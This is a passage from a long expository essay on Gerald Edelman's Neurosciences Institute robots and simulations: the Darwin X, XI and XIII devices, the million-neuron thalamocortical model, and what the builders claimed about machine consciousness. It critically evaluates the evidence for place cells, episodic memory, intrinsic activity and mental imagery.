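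Seth and Edelman suggested that the shrinkage could reflect the selection of specific pathways from a varied repertoire, as the theory of neuronal group selection predicts. Another possible reason is that trained subjects found the platform sooner, so their later recordings were shorter, and a statistical test detects fewer significant effects in less data. The recordings ranged from 450 to 4,994 cycles, or from about a minute and a half to almost the full 1,000 seconds. To check whether recording length explained the shrinkage, they divided each recording in two and repeated the analysis, and they found the same pattern.

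Two other explanations are harder to exclude. The learning rule rescales the strengths of connections inside the hippocampus, which by itself will tend to concentrate influence in fewer of them. A trained machine also takes more regular routes, so it encounters a narrower range of views and may need fewer pathways to respond to them. Driving a trained and an untrained brain along the same route would separate the effect of learning from that of the route.

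Degeneracy causes problems for the method. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a finding by Kispersky and colleagues that the mechanisms that make neural circuits robust can cause Granger analysis to fail. This might happen in the small network if A and B always became active together. The past activity of either would then add nothing to a prediction that already included the other, so the test could leave both out of the causal core, even though R would fall silent if both stopped.

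Seth and Edelman built the wiring themselves, so they did not have to infer it and avoided the most serious error in work on animals. They still relied on the test to decide which connections counted as causes. In a simulation, researchers can check the answer by deleting a supposed core, replaying the same camera images and seeing whether the unit still responds.

### Where Darwin XI had come from and where it was going

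A place unit indicates where the machine is, but remembering a journey requires more information, because different journeys can pass through the same place. Recordings from rats had shown that some hippocampal neurons, called splitter cells, distinguish between such journeys. They fire differently on a shared stretch of path depending on where the animal has come from or where it will go next.

Jason Fleischer and colleagues built Darwin XI to see whether their model of the hippocampus would produce such responses. They tested it in a plus-shaped maze, where it started from different arms and had to reach a goal arm. The robot had a camera, whiskers, a laser range finder and a compass.

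A CA1 unit has a retrospective response if its activity depends on where the machine has been. For example, it might respond in the east arm when the machine started in the north arm, but not when it started in the south arm. A unit has a prospective response if its activity varies with where the machine goes next. For example, it might respond in the north arm when the machine later turns east, but not when it later turns west.

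Fleischer and colleagues found that Darwin XI developed about as many place fields that depended on the journey as ones that did not. This qualitatively matches recordings from rats in a similar maze. In 2003, experimenters reported that neurons with ordinary place, retrospective and prospective responses were all common, and that they had recorded all three types at the same time in the same groups of cells.

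Retrospective responses are easier to explain. Once the machine is inside the east arm, the walls look and feel the same whichever way it came, so any difference in response must come from activity left over from earlier in the run. The model could preserve such activity because each unit carried over part of its previous activity and the connections among CA3 units let signals circulate. Backtraces fit this explanation. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the hippocampus had a stronger influence on journey-dependent units than on other place units.

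Chen and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus has an important role in remembering the past and predicting the future. The conclusion about the future is less secure, because a unit's responses could differ without involving a prediction. A machine that is about to turn left may already be driving slightly closer to the left wall, and its whiskers and range finder would detect the difference. If the goal stayed the same for many runs before it changed, connections would have changed in the meantime, and a unit could respond differently because it was later in training.

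In the rats, both kinds of journey-dependent activity were weaker when the animal chose the wrong arm, and prospective activity fell further. This suggests that the rats' choices depended on prospective activity, or at least that the two had a common cause. The same comparison in Darwin XI would help to show whether its prospective units guided the turn or only accompanied it.

### How much the anatomy had built in

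The resemblance to rats is weaker evidence than it appears, because the designers had modelled the hippocampal areas on measurements in rodents. They also fixed how many units could be active at once, which in Darwin X's CA1 was about 10 per cent, or 40 of 400. Coloured strips on every wall ensured that the view from each part of the room was different. With different views and so few units active at once, different units will tend to be active in different places.

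Place units don't require a detailed simulation of the hippocampus. Chen and colleagues describe a robot by Arleo and colleagues that also developed place units by learning how visual signals go together with signals about movement, and that could also use them to reach a goal. Place-specific activity in Darwin X is therefore poor evidence that it resembles a rat's brain in more detail.

Krichmar, Seth and colleagues wrote that the place units emerged with "only minimal assumptions" about the input from the environment. This is fair if it means that nobody specified where the walls were or which unit should respond in which corner. But the design also included assumptions in the anatomy, the fixed activity levels and the equal weighting of the senses. The researchers could have measured how much each contributed by recording place activity before training, or by giving a subject the same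 number of connections in a scrambled arrangement.

The match with rats is also incomplete. Each repeat of the simulated inhibitory rhythm took 13 simulation cycles, or about 2.6 seconds, while the rat rhythm it imitates repeats several times a second. Edelman attributed the difference to limited computing power. In open spaces, many rat place cells fire whichever way the animal is facing. Krichmar and Hwu's comparison between trials kept the heading the same, so it does not show whether Darwin X's units had this property. Because Darwin X had a forward-facing camera and a direct heading signal, some units may have represented a view instead of a place.

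If the simulated neurons responded to what the machine saw rather than where it was, they would be no less like human neurons. Rolls argues in *Hippocampal Revolutions* that many hippocampal neurons in primates, including humans, respond to the part of the scene the individual is looking at, whereas place cells in rodents represent the animal's location. The builders could have distinguished responses to view from responses to location by leaving the machine in one spot and turning it to face each wall. Rolls's argument is also a reason for caution in applying results from a model of the rodent hippocampus to human memory.

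Nobody had specified the mixture of responses in Darwin XI, so it is less likely to have followed directly from the design. The Granger analysis of Darwin X also led to predictions about the hippocampal pathways. The value of these predictions for neuroscience depends on whether experimenters can confirm them in animals.

### Whether Darwin X had an episodic memory

Edelman went further and wrote that Darwin X combined the "what," "when" and "where" of cues in its surroundings into an episodic memory, which allowed it to find its target. Episodic memory is memory for particular events, such as losing one's keys on a beach last summer. It differs from knowing that keys open doors and from knowing the way to the beach.

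*Forgetting the Unforgettable* defines episodic memory as the ability to recall personal experiences and specific events in their personal time and place. The review lists memory for relative positions separately, as spatial memory, which better describes finding a hidden platform. *Topological Schemas of Memory Spaces* also requires that an animal be able to produce a specific episode and place it among the events before and after it.

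Darwin X clearly learned "where", and the colours and edges on the walls supplied a kind of "what". It is harder to show that it learned "when", because the platform stayed in the same place throughout training and the machine never needed to remember one trial as distinct from another. Each trial adjusted the same connections, leaving only the combined effect of all the trials. A trained subject could head for the platform from the second starting place, but its behaviour could not show whether it had bumped into the blue wall on its third trial. A person who has walked to work for years can likewise follow the route without recalling any particular morning.

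Edelman's best argument is that the machine learned from sequences. Its value signal compared the present with the recent past, and its place units responded in order along a route. This is an advance on Darwin VII, which learned to link a sight with a taste. But the machine learned what usually comes next, which is different from keeping a record of what happened once.

Darwin XI comes closer to showing episodic memory, since its retrospective units carried information about the particular run in progress. The published account describes these responses during the run, so they could be a form of short-term memory, which people without a working hippocampus still have. To show episodic memory, the machine would have to use the information after the run ended.

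Researchers have tested this without language. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide worms and peanuts. The birds prefer worms, but worms decay while peanuts keep. Birds that had learned about the decay searched for worms after a few hours and for peanuts after several days. They had to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Builders could give a Darwin device an equivalent test by moving the platform according to the time since a particular earlier visit.

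Darwin X's memory is more accurately described as spatial, with some sensitivity to sequence, than as episodic. *Forgetting the Unforgettable* classes episodic memory as a form of conscious memory, so anyone who accepts both that classification and Edelman's description of Darwin X as having episodic memory would have to conclude that it was conscious. Edelman did not believe this, and he called machine consciousness "at best a remote prospect" in the article containing that description.

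### Memories that did not transfer

Krichmar, who led the work on Darwin X, later called the institute's models of the hippocampus and long-term memory "brittle" in *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact* (2021). They could not transfer information from one task to another or generalise.

Rats that have practised in a water maze where the hidden platform moves every day can learn its new location after a single trial. They have learned that there is always a platform and that it stays put for the day. Darwin X lacked this general knowledge of the task. It stored its knowledge of the platform in connections from CA1 to the value and motor areas, which linked particular places with particular headings. If the platform moved, those connections would lead the machine to the old location until new trials had changed them.

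Krichmar's later laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, addressed part of the problem by adding another brain area. Chen and colleagues explain that a network often overwrites what it learned from one task when it learns another. Tiffany Hwu and Krichmar built a model in which a simulated medial prefrontal cortex represents the current context, such as which room the robot is in. It acts through the hippocampus to activate a different small set of units for each context, so learning in one room disturbs less of what the robot learned in another.

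Researchers tested the model on a Toyota robot that fetched objects from two rooms. The robot could switch between the rooms without confusing them, even though some objects were in both, and it quickly learned to fetch new objects in a familiar room. It also fetched some objects it had not been trained to fetch.

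## Thalamocortical simulations and the last spiking devices

By Edelman's own account, all the devices described so far were active only while they received signals from the world. "In between signals, they went dark," he told Kruglinski (2009) in *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?* The institute had by then made a simulation that kept firing on its own.

The equations for Darwin X show why activity died out without input. The CA1 unit in the earlier worked example had an activity of 0.51 and a total input of 0.475. If no further signals reach it, its activity falls to 0.48 in the next cycle and 0.41 in the cycle after. In the eleventh cycle, after about two seconds, its activity drops below the threshold of 0.05 and becomes zero. The unit then stays silent until another unit excites it. Loops between units could prolong the activity, but according to Edelman they did not sustain it.

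In Edelman's theory, signals from the eyes or ears alter a conscious brain's dynamic core, but the thalamus and cortex together sustain it. A person lying awake in a dark, silent room still has thoughts and images, and a dreaming person has vivid experiences with almost no sensory input. Edelman said of the new simulation that "the brain is already speaking to itself", and he considered this property necessary for a conscious artifact.

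However, intrinsic activity (neural firing that continues without sensory input) is not sufficient for consciousness. Edelman followed the psychologist William James in describing consciousness as what people lose in deep, dreamless sleep, and the cortex stays active during that sleep. Hill and Tononi (2005), in *Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system*, explain that cortical neurons begin to oscillate slowly as the brain falls asleep, and that circuits between the thalamus and the cortex synchronise them. A simulation can therefore be continuously active and still resemble a sleeping brain more than a waking one.

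### Fast rhythms in a model without a body

The institute had been simulating thalamocortical circuits since the 1990s, separately from its robots. In *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system*, Lumer, Edelman and Tononi (1997) built a network of about 65,000 spiking neurons, which fired separate pulses, unlike the averaged units of Darwin VII and Darwin X. The network represented parts of two visual areas of the cortex and the corresponding regions of the thalamus. It also included the inhibitory layer around the thalamic relay stations, which Darwin X lacked.

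When the researchers gave the network visual input, neurons throughout it occasionally fired together at 20 to 60 cycles per second. This range includes the rhythm of about 40 cycles that Edelman had cited from the visual cortex of cats. Nobody had programmed the rhythm into the network. The researchers altered parts of the network to learn where the rhythm came from. They found that circuits within the model's cortex could sustain it by themselves, while loops through the thalamus amplified it.

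In a companion paper, Lumer and his colleagues disturbed the timing of the spikes to test what synchrony contributed, a kind of test that the Darwin VIII experiment lacked. However, the 1997 network had no body or task, so the test could show changes in how its neurons fired but not in behaviour, such as turning towards the wrong object.

### A million neurons from three species

*Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) describes the simulation that Edelman was so pleased with, which had a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician at the institute, ran it on a cluster of 60 processors. He and Edelman started with the thalamocortical system because human consciousness depends on it. No single species had supplied all the measurements they needed, so they combined data from several.

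| Part of the model | Source of the data |
|---|---|
| Folded surface of the cortex and long-range connections | Brain scans of people |
| Local wiring in six layers | Visual cortex of cats |
| Firing patterns of individual neurons | Rat neurons recorded outside the body |
| Branching of thalamic neurons | Studies of the thalamic relay station for vision |

The scans used diffusion tensor imaging, which reveals bundles of nerve fibres from the way water moves along them. One scan was of Izhikevich's own brain. The method misses small bundles, so the model lacked them. A million neurons would have been too sparse on a full-sized surface, so the researchers shrank the model brain to a quarter of its width, which made the cortex about 40 millimetres across. Signals took up to 20 milliseconds to travel between distant areas.

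The model had 22 types of neuron, 17 in the cortex and 5 in the thalamus. The thalamus had relay nuclei for particular senses, other nuclei with less specific connections, and the surrounding inhibitory layer. The model's anatomy was therefore much closer to the system in Edelman's theory than that of any Darwin device described earlier. However, every cortical area had essentially the same local circuit, which came from a visual area.

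Friedman (2009) reported in *Reverse Engineering the Brain* that the model also included the hippocampus, but Izhikevich and Edelman describe no hippocampal circuit. The thalamus was the only structure they modelled beneath the cortex, though they simulated the effects of dopamine and of a brainstem system that activates the cortex.

### How a simulated neuron fires

Izhikevich's equations for a spiking neuron use two changing quantities. One is the voltage across the cell's membrane, v, and the other is a recovery variable, u, which makes a neuron that has just fired harder to excite:

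C dv/dt = k (v − vᵣ)(v − vₜ) − u + I

du/dt = a [ b (v − vᵣ) − u ]

I is the current from other neurons, vᵣ is the resting voltage and vₜ is a threshold. C sets how much current it takes to change the voltage, and k, a and b are constants that differ between types of neuron. When v reaches a fixed peak, the neuron has fired, and the program resets v and raises u.

For the main excitatory neurons in Darwin XIII, which used the same equations, C is 80, k is 3, the resting voltage is −60 millivolts and the threshold is −50. Suppose u is zero and the voltage is −55. Without input, the first equation gives 3 × 5 × (−5) / 80, so the voltage falls by about 0.9 millivolts per millisecond, back towards rest. An input of 100 picoamperes reverses this, and the voltage rises by about 0.3 millivolts per millisecond. At −45, it rises by about 2.8 millivolts per millisecond even without input, and the rise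 keeps getting faster until the neuron fires.

Edelman told Kruglinski that even an expert could not tell the simulated spikes from real ones. The resemblance is useful, but Izhikevich designed the equations to reproduce recorded firing patterns, and they leave out the separate ion flows that produce those patterns in a living cell.

The connections changed through spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A connection strengthens when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens when it fires shortly afterwards. The rule therefore strengthens connections whose signals arrive in time to help cause a spike. In the 2008 model, sections of a neuron's branches could fire separately, so a connection could change even when the whole neuron had not fired. Dopamine affected how fast the connections changed.

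### Half an hour of random signals

A network without spikes cannot produce new ones, so Izhikevich and Edelman started this model with a few random spikes. At first its activity also died out, within about a second. This happened regardless of the number of initial spikes or the initial strength of the connections, even in a network of 10 million neurons.

The researchers then added a random signal at every synapse, on average once per simulated second. Real synapses also release small signals when the sending neuron has not fired. Each simulated neuron had about 500 synapses, so it received about 500 random signals per simulated second. The signals continued for 30 simulated minutes while experience changed the connections. The network stayed active when the researchers switched the random signals off, and they ran it for another simulated half hour with no outside input. At one minute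 of computing per simulated second, the full hour would have taken about two and a half days.

Edelman told Friedman that the model "takes off on its own" when somebody stimulates it. It did so only after the half hour of random signals; before this training, its activity had stopped within a second. The intrinsic activity required learning as well as anatomy, because learning had strengthened chains of connections along which spikes could circulate.

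Other simulations with much less anatomy also stayed active after stimulation. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland was modelling a single column of cortex from a two-week-old rat, and according to Friedman, that model stayed active after a few stimulations. On Edelman's theory, a single column could not be conscious, because consciousness requires exchanges between many areas. Intrinsic activity therefore removes one objection to a simulated brain, but it is weak evidence that the simulation resembles a conscious brain.

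### Rhythms of waking and of sleep

Izhikevich and Edelman compared the model's activity with recordings from animals and people. The main excitatory neurons fired two or three times a second, and one group of inhibitory neurons fired more than 20 times a second, much as in living animals. Rhythms also differed between areas. For example, the areas corresponding to movement and touch had a strong beta rhythm of about 20 cycles per second. Since the local circuit was the same everywhere, they concluded that these differences came largely from the long-range connections. This is the model's best result, because nobody had built these differences into the model, and it supports the institute's belief that the connections between regions matter as much as the neurons.

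Edelman mentioned beta and gamma waves to Kruglinski and said they were just like those of a regular cortex. The gamma rhythm, at 40 to 50 cycles per second, was strong locally but differed in timing from place to place, so it almost vanished when the researchers averaged over about a centimetre. The same thing happens in recordings from the human scalp. The most prominent rhythms in the network as a whole were slower: delta, at 1 to 3 cycles per second, which is typical of sleep, and alpha, at about 10, which is typical of an idling human cortex.

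Waves of activity also appeared and disappeared across the simulated cortex, travelling at about 10 centimetres per second. Waves travel at similar speeds in slices of cortex in a dish and in the visual cortex of anaesthetised rats, but faster in the motor cortex of monkeys. These similarities are evidence that the model behaves like cortical tissue, but they cannot show that it behaves like a conscious brain, because slices and anaesthetised rats have similar waves.

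The researchers also converted the activity into the signal a brain scanner would measure. Over minutes, activity rose in some groups of areas while it fell in others, as happens in people at rest. Edelman called this the model's rest state and compared it to that of people who are not thinking of anything.

### One extra spike

With the random signals off, the simulation was deterministic, so two runs from the same starting state would be identical. Izhikevich and Edelman repeated a run but added a single spike to one neuron in the frontal cortex. The two runs looked alike at first, but within half a second the extra spike had set off a cascade of additional and missing spikes that changed the activity of every neuron. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the choice of neuron made no significant difference.

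Izhikevich and Edelman wrote that this result could mean either that single spikes are too volatile to matter and only statistical patterns count, or that every spike helps determine what a brain does next. To support the second interpretation, they cited experiments in which people noticed the stimulation of a single touch fibre and rats responded to the stimulation of a single neuron in the cortex.

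The two readings are compatible. One spike can change the details of all later activity while the average firing of large groups stays much the same, as a small disturbance can change next month's weather without changing the climate. Living neurons are always noisy, so an animal that recognises its food bowl every day must rely on features of its brain activity that survive such disturbances. The 2008 model had not yet been tested for this kind of stability. Its builders were only beginning to test how it responded to input, and had not given it a recognition task.

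### Cat, human or mammal

Edelman told Kruglinski that the model's neurons were connected through anatomy "equivalent to that of a cat brain". This was only partly right, because the local wiring came from cats but the shape of the cortex and the long-range connections came from people. Izhikevich gave the title *Large scale model of the human brain* to a 2009 lecture summary that described the same model, with the same million neurons and findings. The title of the 2008 paper, which refers to mammals, is the most accurate of the three descriptions.

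Edelman may have been thinking of an earlier project. The Neurosciences Institute's publication list includes a 1999 conference abstract by Christian Habeck, Edelman and Tononi on sleep and waking in a large-scale model of the cat thalamocortical system. Or he may have meant to indicate the model's size, but a cat's cortex has roughly 250 million neurons, far more than the model had.

The institute once simulated a network the size of a human brain. According to institute text that Gruber (2013) reposted in *large brain simulations*, the network, a simpler version of the thalamocortical model, had 100 billion neurons and a million billion synapses, with no learning at its synapses. Simulating one second of its activity took 50 days on 27 processors. The run gave the institute an estimate of how much computing a model of that size would need.

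### Why the large model stayed out of the robots

The 2008 model was a program without sensors or motors, although Edelman called it "our device". Izhikevich and Edelman did not connect it to a robot, and no one appears to have published an account of doing so later. One obstacle was that the model ran too slowly to control a robot. Darwin VII needed a new motor command about every 200 milliseconds, and the model would have taken 12 seconds to simulate that much activity.

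Edelman planned to solve this with a smaller computer. He told Friedman that his group had designed one that measured about 10 inches by 3, weighed a few pounds, fitted inside a brain-based device and was more powerful than the seven-foot-high cluster. Kwabena Boahen's laboratory at Stanford was working on the same problem with Neurogrid, a set of 16 chips meant to simulate a million neurons in real time on less than 10 watts. The institute's last two published robots had much smaller networks, which ran on an ordinary desktop computer instead.

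Putting the model in a robot would have taken more than a faster computer. The builders would also have had to decide where camera signals entered the thalamus and which cortical neurons moved the wheels, and then find out whether the network could steer reliably when a single spike could alter its later activity. A robot would have tested the model in a way that comparing rhythms could not, because the model's activity would have had to guide the robot's behavior.

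### A robot that continued with its camera off

The robots that followed were part of the institute's effort to build a conscious artifact, for which it had drawn up a roadmap in 2006. DARPA partly funded the first of these robots, according to the acknowledgements in *Temporal sequence learning in reentrantly coupled winner-take-all networks of spiking neurons* (2013), a conference summary. That robot's task was to learn a sequence of movements and repeat it from memory.

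McKinstry and Edelman simulated two cortical areas, A and B, each with 1,600 excitatory and 400 inhibitory neurons. Both were winner-take-all networks, in which active neurons excite their close neighbours and suppress neurons in a wide ring around them, so a few small patches stay active while the rest fall quiet. Each picture the network receives produces its own set of patches.

Area B copies area A with a short delay, which allows the network to learn the order of events. When the input changes from picture 4 to picture 5, for example, area A switches to the pattern for 5 while area B still holds the pattern for 4. For a moment both are active, and the connections from pattern 4 in B to pattern 5 in A strengthen. After training, pattern 4 in B is enough to start pattern 5 in A without any picture. B then copies pattern 5, which starts pattern 6 in A, and so on.

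In the first test, McKinstry and Edelman presented eight random patterns in a fixed order, one second each, four times over. By the fourth round, activity for the next pattern was appearing early, about a quarter of a second after the current pattern began. They then stopped the input and the learning. In all five versions, each with different random wiring, the network kept repeating the eight patterns in the right order, but faster than in training, at about a tenth of a second per pattern. If the researchers presented pattern 6 out of turn, the network switched to it and continued from there.

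The robot was a seated humanoid about 20 inches high, with a camera pointed at its left hand. The researchers put a bright object in the hand and moved the arm through four postures by injecting current into a simulated motor area. They did this in three stages of about 20 seconds each. The robot learned first to tell the four views apart, then to link each view with the posture that produced it, and finally to link each view with the next.

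After the researchers cut off the camera's input, the arm kept moving through the four postures. All five subjects kept the right order, though one consistently cut a corner. The researchers later restored the input and held the bright object in one of the four places. In 19 of 20 trials, the robot moved its hand there and kept it still until they took the object away, then resumed the sequence.

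This robot's network stayed active without sensory input, and McKinstry and Edelman contrasted it with their earlier winner-take-all network, which had needed such input. But its intrinsic activity was a loop of four postures that the robot had just practised. If a posture occurred twice in a sequence, the network could not determine which posture should follow it, because it retained only the immediately preceding pattern.

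McKinstry and Edelman wrote that reentry between the two areas was necessary for switching between patterns in the right order. This was true of their design, where A and B divided the work, but the task itself does not require an exchange between two areas. Darwin XIII later learned sequences mainly through connections between the layers of a single area. McKinstry and Edelman also conceded that a network of units with average firing rates, like those in the older devices, might have done just as well. They used spiking neurons because animals have them. Simulating these neurons made the robot run about three times slower than real time, even though it had only some 6,500 of them.

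### Turning a wooden block in memory

Darwin XIII used the ability to replay a sequence to solve a problem. In 1971, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional objects and asked whether both showed the same object. The time people took to answer increased linearly with the angle between the two views, which suggested that they were rotating one object in their minds until it lined up with the other.

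McKinstry and colleagues thought this ability might come from watching things turn. If a person has often seen an object rotate, one view could call up the next, and so on. They gave their humanoid a version of the task called delayed matching to sample, in which the two objects appear one after the other. The objects were J-shaped wooden constructions that were mirror images of each other, so rotating one in the plane could not make it match the other. Each could appear in four orientations, 90 degrees apart.

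Each trial lasted five seconds. The robot saw the first object for one second, then a blind covered its camera for a second while the apparatus turned or switched the object. The robot saw the second object for one second before the blind came down again. It then had two seconds to touch a transparent panel with its left arm if the objects were the same, or had to keep still if they were different.

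Its simulated nervous system had 20,359 spiking neurons in six areas. One area received the camera image, and a second, the visual features area, produced a different pattern for each of the eight views. The sequence area replayed learned series of these patterns. The working memory area held the pattern for the first object, and the decision area compared that pattern with the sequence area's current output. The motor area moved the arm.

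Neurons in the decision area fired only when the working memory and sequence areas held the same pattern. The voltage-dependent connections from working memory on their own could not make these neurons fire, and the ordinary connections from the sequence area were too weak to do so alone.

McKinstry and colleagues trained the robot in three stages:

1. They showed it the eight views until each produced its own pattern.
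2. They taught it to touch the panel for identical pairs, over 64 trials in which the two objects always had the same orientation. On a random half of the trials, the program moved the arm. If the objects happened to match, simulated dopamine strengthened the connections from the decision area to the motor area.
3. They showed it each object turning counter-clockwise through all four orientations, five times in a row. The robot only watched.

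The researchers switched off learning and tested five subjects on all 64 possible pairs, once before and once after the third stage. Before it had seen anything rotate, the robot was supposed to treat a turned object as different.

| Test | Pairs | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing rotation | Identical object and orientation | 40 | 39 |
| Before seeing rotation | All others, including the same object turned | 280 | 276 |
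| After seeing rotation | Same object in any orientation | 160 | 154 |
| After seeing rotation | Different objects | 160 | 140 |

The robot was right in 294 of the 320 trials in the second test, or 92 per cent. Nobody had rewarded it for matching turned objects, and the first test showed that it did not match turned objects before the third stage, so watching the objects turn caused the change.

The experience also made the robot more prone to false matches. It wrongly matched different objects at most 4 times in 160 trials before the third stage, and 20 times afterwards. McKinstry and colleagues attribute errors of this kind to noisy activity that weakly excites the decision area. The replay probably made them more common, because the sequence area now passed through several patterns in each trial, and each could cause a false match.

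### What the response times measured

In one recorded trial, the first object was upright and the second was the same object turned 90 degrees. After the blind came down for the second time, the sequence area held the pattern for 90 degrees for about half a second, then moved through the patterns for 180 and 270 degrees and back to zero. When the pattern matched working memory, the decision area fired and the arm reached out. Responses came later when the sequence area had to take more steps, and the average response time rose in proportion to the angle, as it had for Shepard and Metzler's volunteers.

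Darwin XIII matches people less closely than this suggests. It had seen the objects turn in only one direction, so it could replay the views only in that order. In the recorded trial, it went through 270 degrees to undo a turn of 90. A person can turn an object either way and usually takes the shorter route, so human response times are longest at around 180 degrees, while the robot's continued to rise up to 270.

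The straight line also follows almost directly from the design. Each step in the replay takes about the same time, so three steps take about three times as long as one. McKinstry and colleagues expected the same result for any learned series of pictures, even one unrelated to rotation. If a robot like this one had learned the series cup, tree, shoe, key, it would take longer to get from cup to key than from cup to tree. They proposed testing people on such series. The same pattern in people would support the idea that mental rotation is a case of sequence learning, and would mean that response times alone are poor evidence that people rotate an image in their minds.

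Darwin XIII did not represent rotation itself. Its pattern for an object was an overall response to a view it had already seen, with no edges or corners that it could move. McKinstry and colleagues acknowledged that it could not rotate a new object and that a network of this kind could store only a few objects. People can mentally rotate an unfamiliar shape on first sight. A sequence-learning model could explain this only if it learned how edges and surfaces move in general, which the researchers left for later work.

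They also made testable predictions about living subjects. For example, an animal raised in the dark should be unable to match rotated objects until it has watched objects turn, and people who have seen objects turn but could never handle them should succeed. A 2015 model of mental rotation by Seepanomwan and colleagues had already controlled a virtual humanoid robot, but it did not explain the ability by sequence learning.

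### Why the builders spoke of imagery

McKinstry and colleagues used a definition by the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and his co-authors, who say that mental imagery occurs when a representation of the kind formed early in perception is present but the person is not perceiving the object. Darwin XIII's sequence area fits this definition fairly well. With the blind down, it produced patterns that closely resembled those it had produced while the robot watched a real object turn, and in the same order.

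The researchers' second comparison is less convincing. They recorded every neuron during trials with identical pairs, before and after the robot had seen rotation, and found that most of the active neurons were active in both conditions (87 per cent in the main excitatory layer of the sequence area). But the robot saw the same objects for two seconds in both kinds of trial, so the camera input would have produced much of the overlap whether or not any imagery followed. Comparing only the seconds when the blind was down would have been a better test.

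Kosslyn's definition covers what a brain represents but not what imagery is like for the person who has it, so a machine can meet it without having any experience. McKinstry and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They wrote that Darwin XIII was not performing mental rotation as a human would, and called imagery in people a conscious experience. They also predicted that people could rotate objects without being aware of it, and suggested testing this with a distracting task. If the prediction is right, success at mental rotation is no sign of consciousness even in a person. People with aphantasia, who report having no visual images, can also solve mental rotation problems.

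Darwin XIII showed that a small network can use a memory of how the world changes to make a judgment about something it can no longer see. Darwin VII could not do this because it responded only to the block in front of it. Edelman had argued that consciousness helps an animal plan by letting it imagine things that are not there, and Darwin XIII had a simple form of one ability that such planning would need. However, it did not plan, and it always replayed its sequence in the same order.

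Its inner activity was not continuous either, because the program reset the working memory and decision areas to a resting state at the end of every trial. Without the reset, the memory of one object would have interfered with the next. The model also lacked thalamocortical loops like those of the 2008 model. The researchers labelled the neurons that received the camera image thalamic, but these neurons sent signals to the cortex and received none back.

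### Robots and simulations after the institute

Krichmar's laboratory at Irvine is the most direct successor to the Darwin project, and it calls its machines neurorobots. One of them, CARL-SJR, has a rounded shell covered with trackballs and flashes coloured lights when stroked. Its network of spiking neurons learned to distinguish hand movements across the shell, and the researchers could tell from spike timing how somebody was touching it.

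In their 2020 review, Chen and colleagues argue that such robots can help explain how neural activity produces behaviour, both in animals and in artificial networks whose workings are hard to interpret. The same reasoning lay behind the recordings from Darwin X. They discuss robots that help explain perception, memory, navigation, attention, movement and social interaction. They do not list consciousness, although Krichmar returned to Edelman's goal of a conscious artifact in his own paper a year later.

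Other laboratories have applied the approach to particular animals. Martin Pearson and colleagues built Whiskerbot, which sweeps artificial whiskers back and forth like a rat and turns its snout towards whatever they touch. It uses a simulation of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, to choose between exploring, turning towards an object and heading for a target. Another group built a swimming robot modelled on the lamprey, an eel-like fish. The robot approaches some colours and flees from others. These projects follow Edelman in using real bodies and surroundings, but each models a limited set of circuits for one kind of behaviour.

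Simulations of the cortex have grown much larger since the 2008 model. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, published in 2024, describes a simulation of every area in one human hemisphere, with 3.5 million neurons and 43 billion synapses. That is about 12,000 synapses per neuron, compared with about 500 in Izhikevich and Edelman's model. The 2024 model's activity resembled recordings from resting people in some respects, but only after the researchers strengthened the connections between areas. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Fugaku fills a building, so the gap between the largest simulated brains and those that fit in a robot is as wide as it was when Edelman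 described his 10-inch computer.

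## What the builders said about machine consciousness

In books, interviews and papers from 1989 onwards, Edelman and his colleagues discussed conscious machines but did not call any existing Darwin device conscious. Edelman thought from early on that somebody could in principle build a conscious artifact. In 2006 he told his staff that the time had come to build one, and by 2011 he was making the case for it in print.

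The builders' opinions cannot settle whether a device was conscious, because they had only its behaviour and recorded activity to go on. They are better evidence of what the builders believed they had achieved. Edelman was willing to make large claims. According to Scientific American, he said of immunology in 1988 that there was darkness before he came to it and light afterwards. If he had believed that one of his machines was conscious, he would probably have said so.

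### The closest they came to an exception

In the same 1988 New York Times Magazine cover story, Edelman called one of his automata his "creature" and said that he could only observe it, "like God". Four years later he told John Horgan that Darwin IV was a "real creature", not a robot. Horgan objected that "creature" and "brain" were metaphors, since Darwin IV was still a robot running on a computer. Edelman replied that programmers could make a robot do the same things, but they would be faking biological behaviour, whereas Darwin IV's was authentic.

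This is a strong claim, but it concerns only behaviour and its causes. Edelman thought that even in people, some behaviour happens without consciousness. He told Kruglinski that someone who touches a hot stove pulls the finger away by reflex and becomes conscious of the pain afterwards.

In the 2005 interview, Edelman said that a brain-based device has a brain "very similar to ours". He meant that it worked on the same principles, and he listed its abilities as learning, conditioning and finding its position in a room. He came closer to a claim about consciousness in 2009, when Kruglinski asked when the first conscious artifact would come out of his laboratory. Edelman described the large thalamocortical simulation, which he said had "lovely properties" that a conscious artifact would need. He gave no date and did not say that those properties were enough.

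Krichmar described more modest aims, telling HPCwire (2000) that the main objective was to use NOMAD, the wheeled machine, to test theories of the brain. He said the group could also use the simulated brain to model a neurological disease.

Other builders of robots with simulated neural networks have claimed more. White (2016), in a paper with the roboticist Jun Tani, wrote that Tani's robots demonstrate the emergence of a minimal self-consciousness. Tani's networks have a lower level that responds to rapid changes in the surroundings and a higher level that follows slower patterns. While events match the network's predictions, nothing in its activity separates the robot from its environment. When a prediction fails, the activity becomes incoherent, and Tani takes this to be when a self appears. But an engineer can measure failed predictions in any machine that makes predictions, so the recordings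 alone are weak evidence of experience. Edelman's group had complete recordings of its own machines and did not draw such a conclusion from them.

### From possibility to plan

Edelman first discussed machine consciousness in detail in his 1989 book *The Remembered Present*. In a passage quoted in an online forum post (Fehlinger 2000), he asked whether a conscious artifact would have to be made of the same carbon chemistry as living things. Functionalist philosophers hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on its material. Edelman gave the material more weight. He expected "severe (but not unique) constraints" on the design, because consciousness in animals depends on an intricate anatomy and on the chemistry of synapses. On this view, other materials might work, but only in a few designs.

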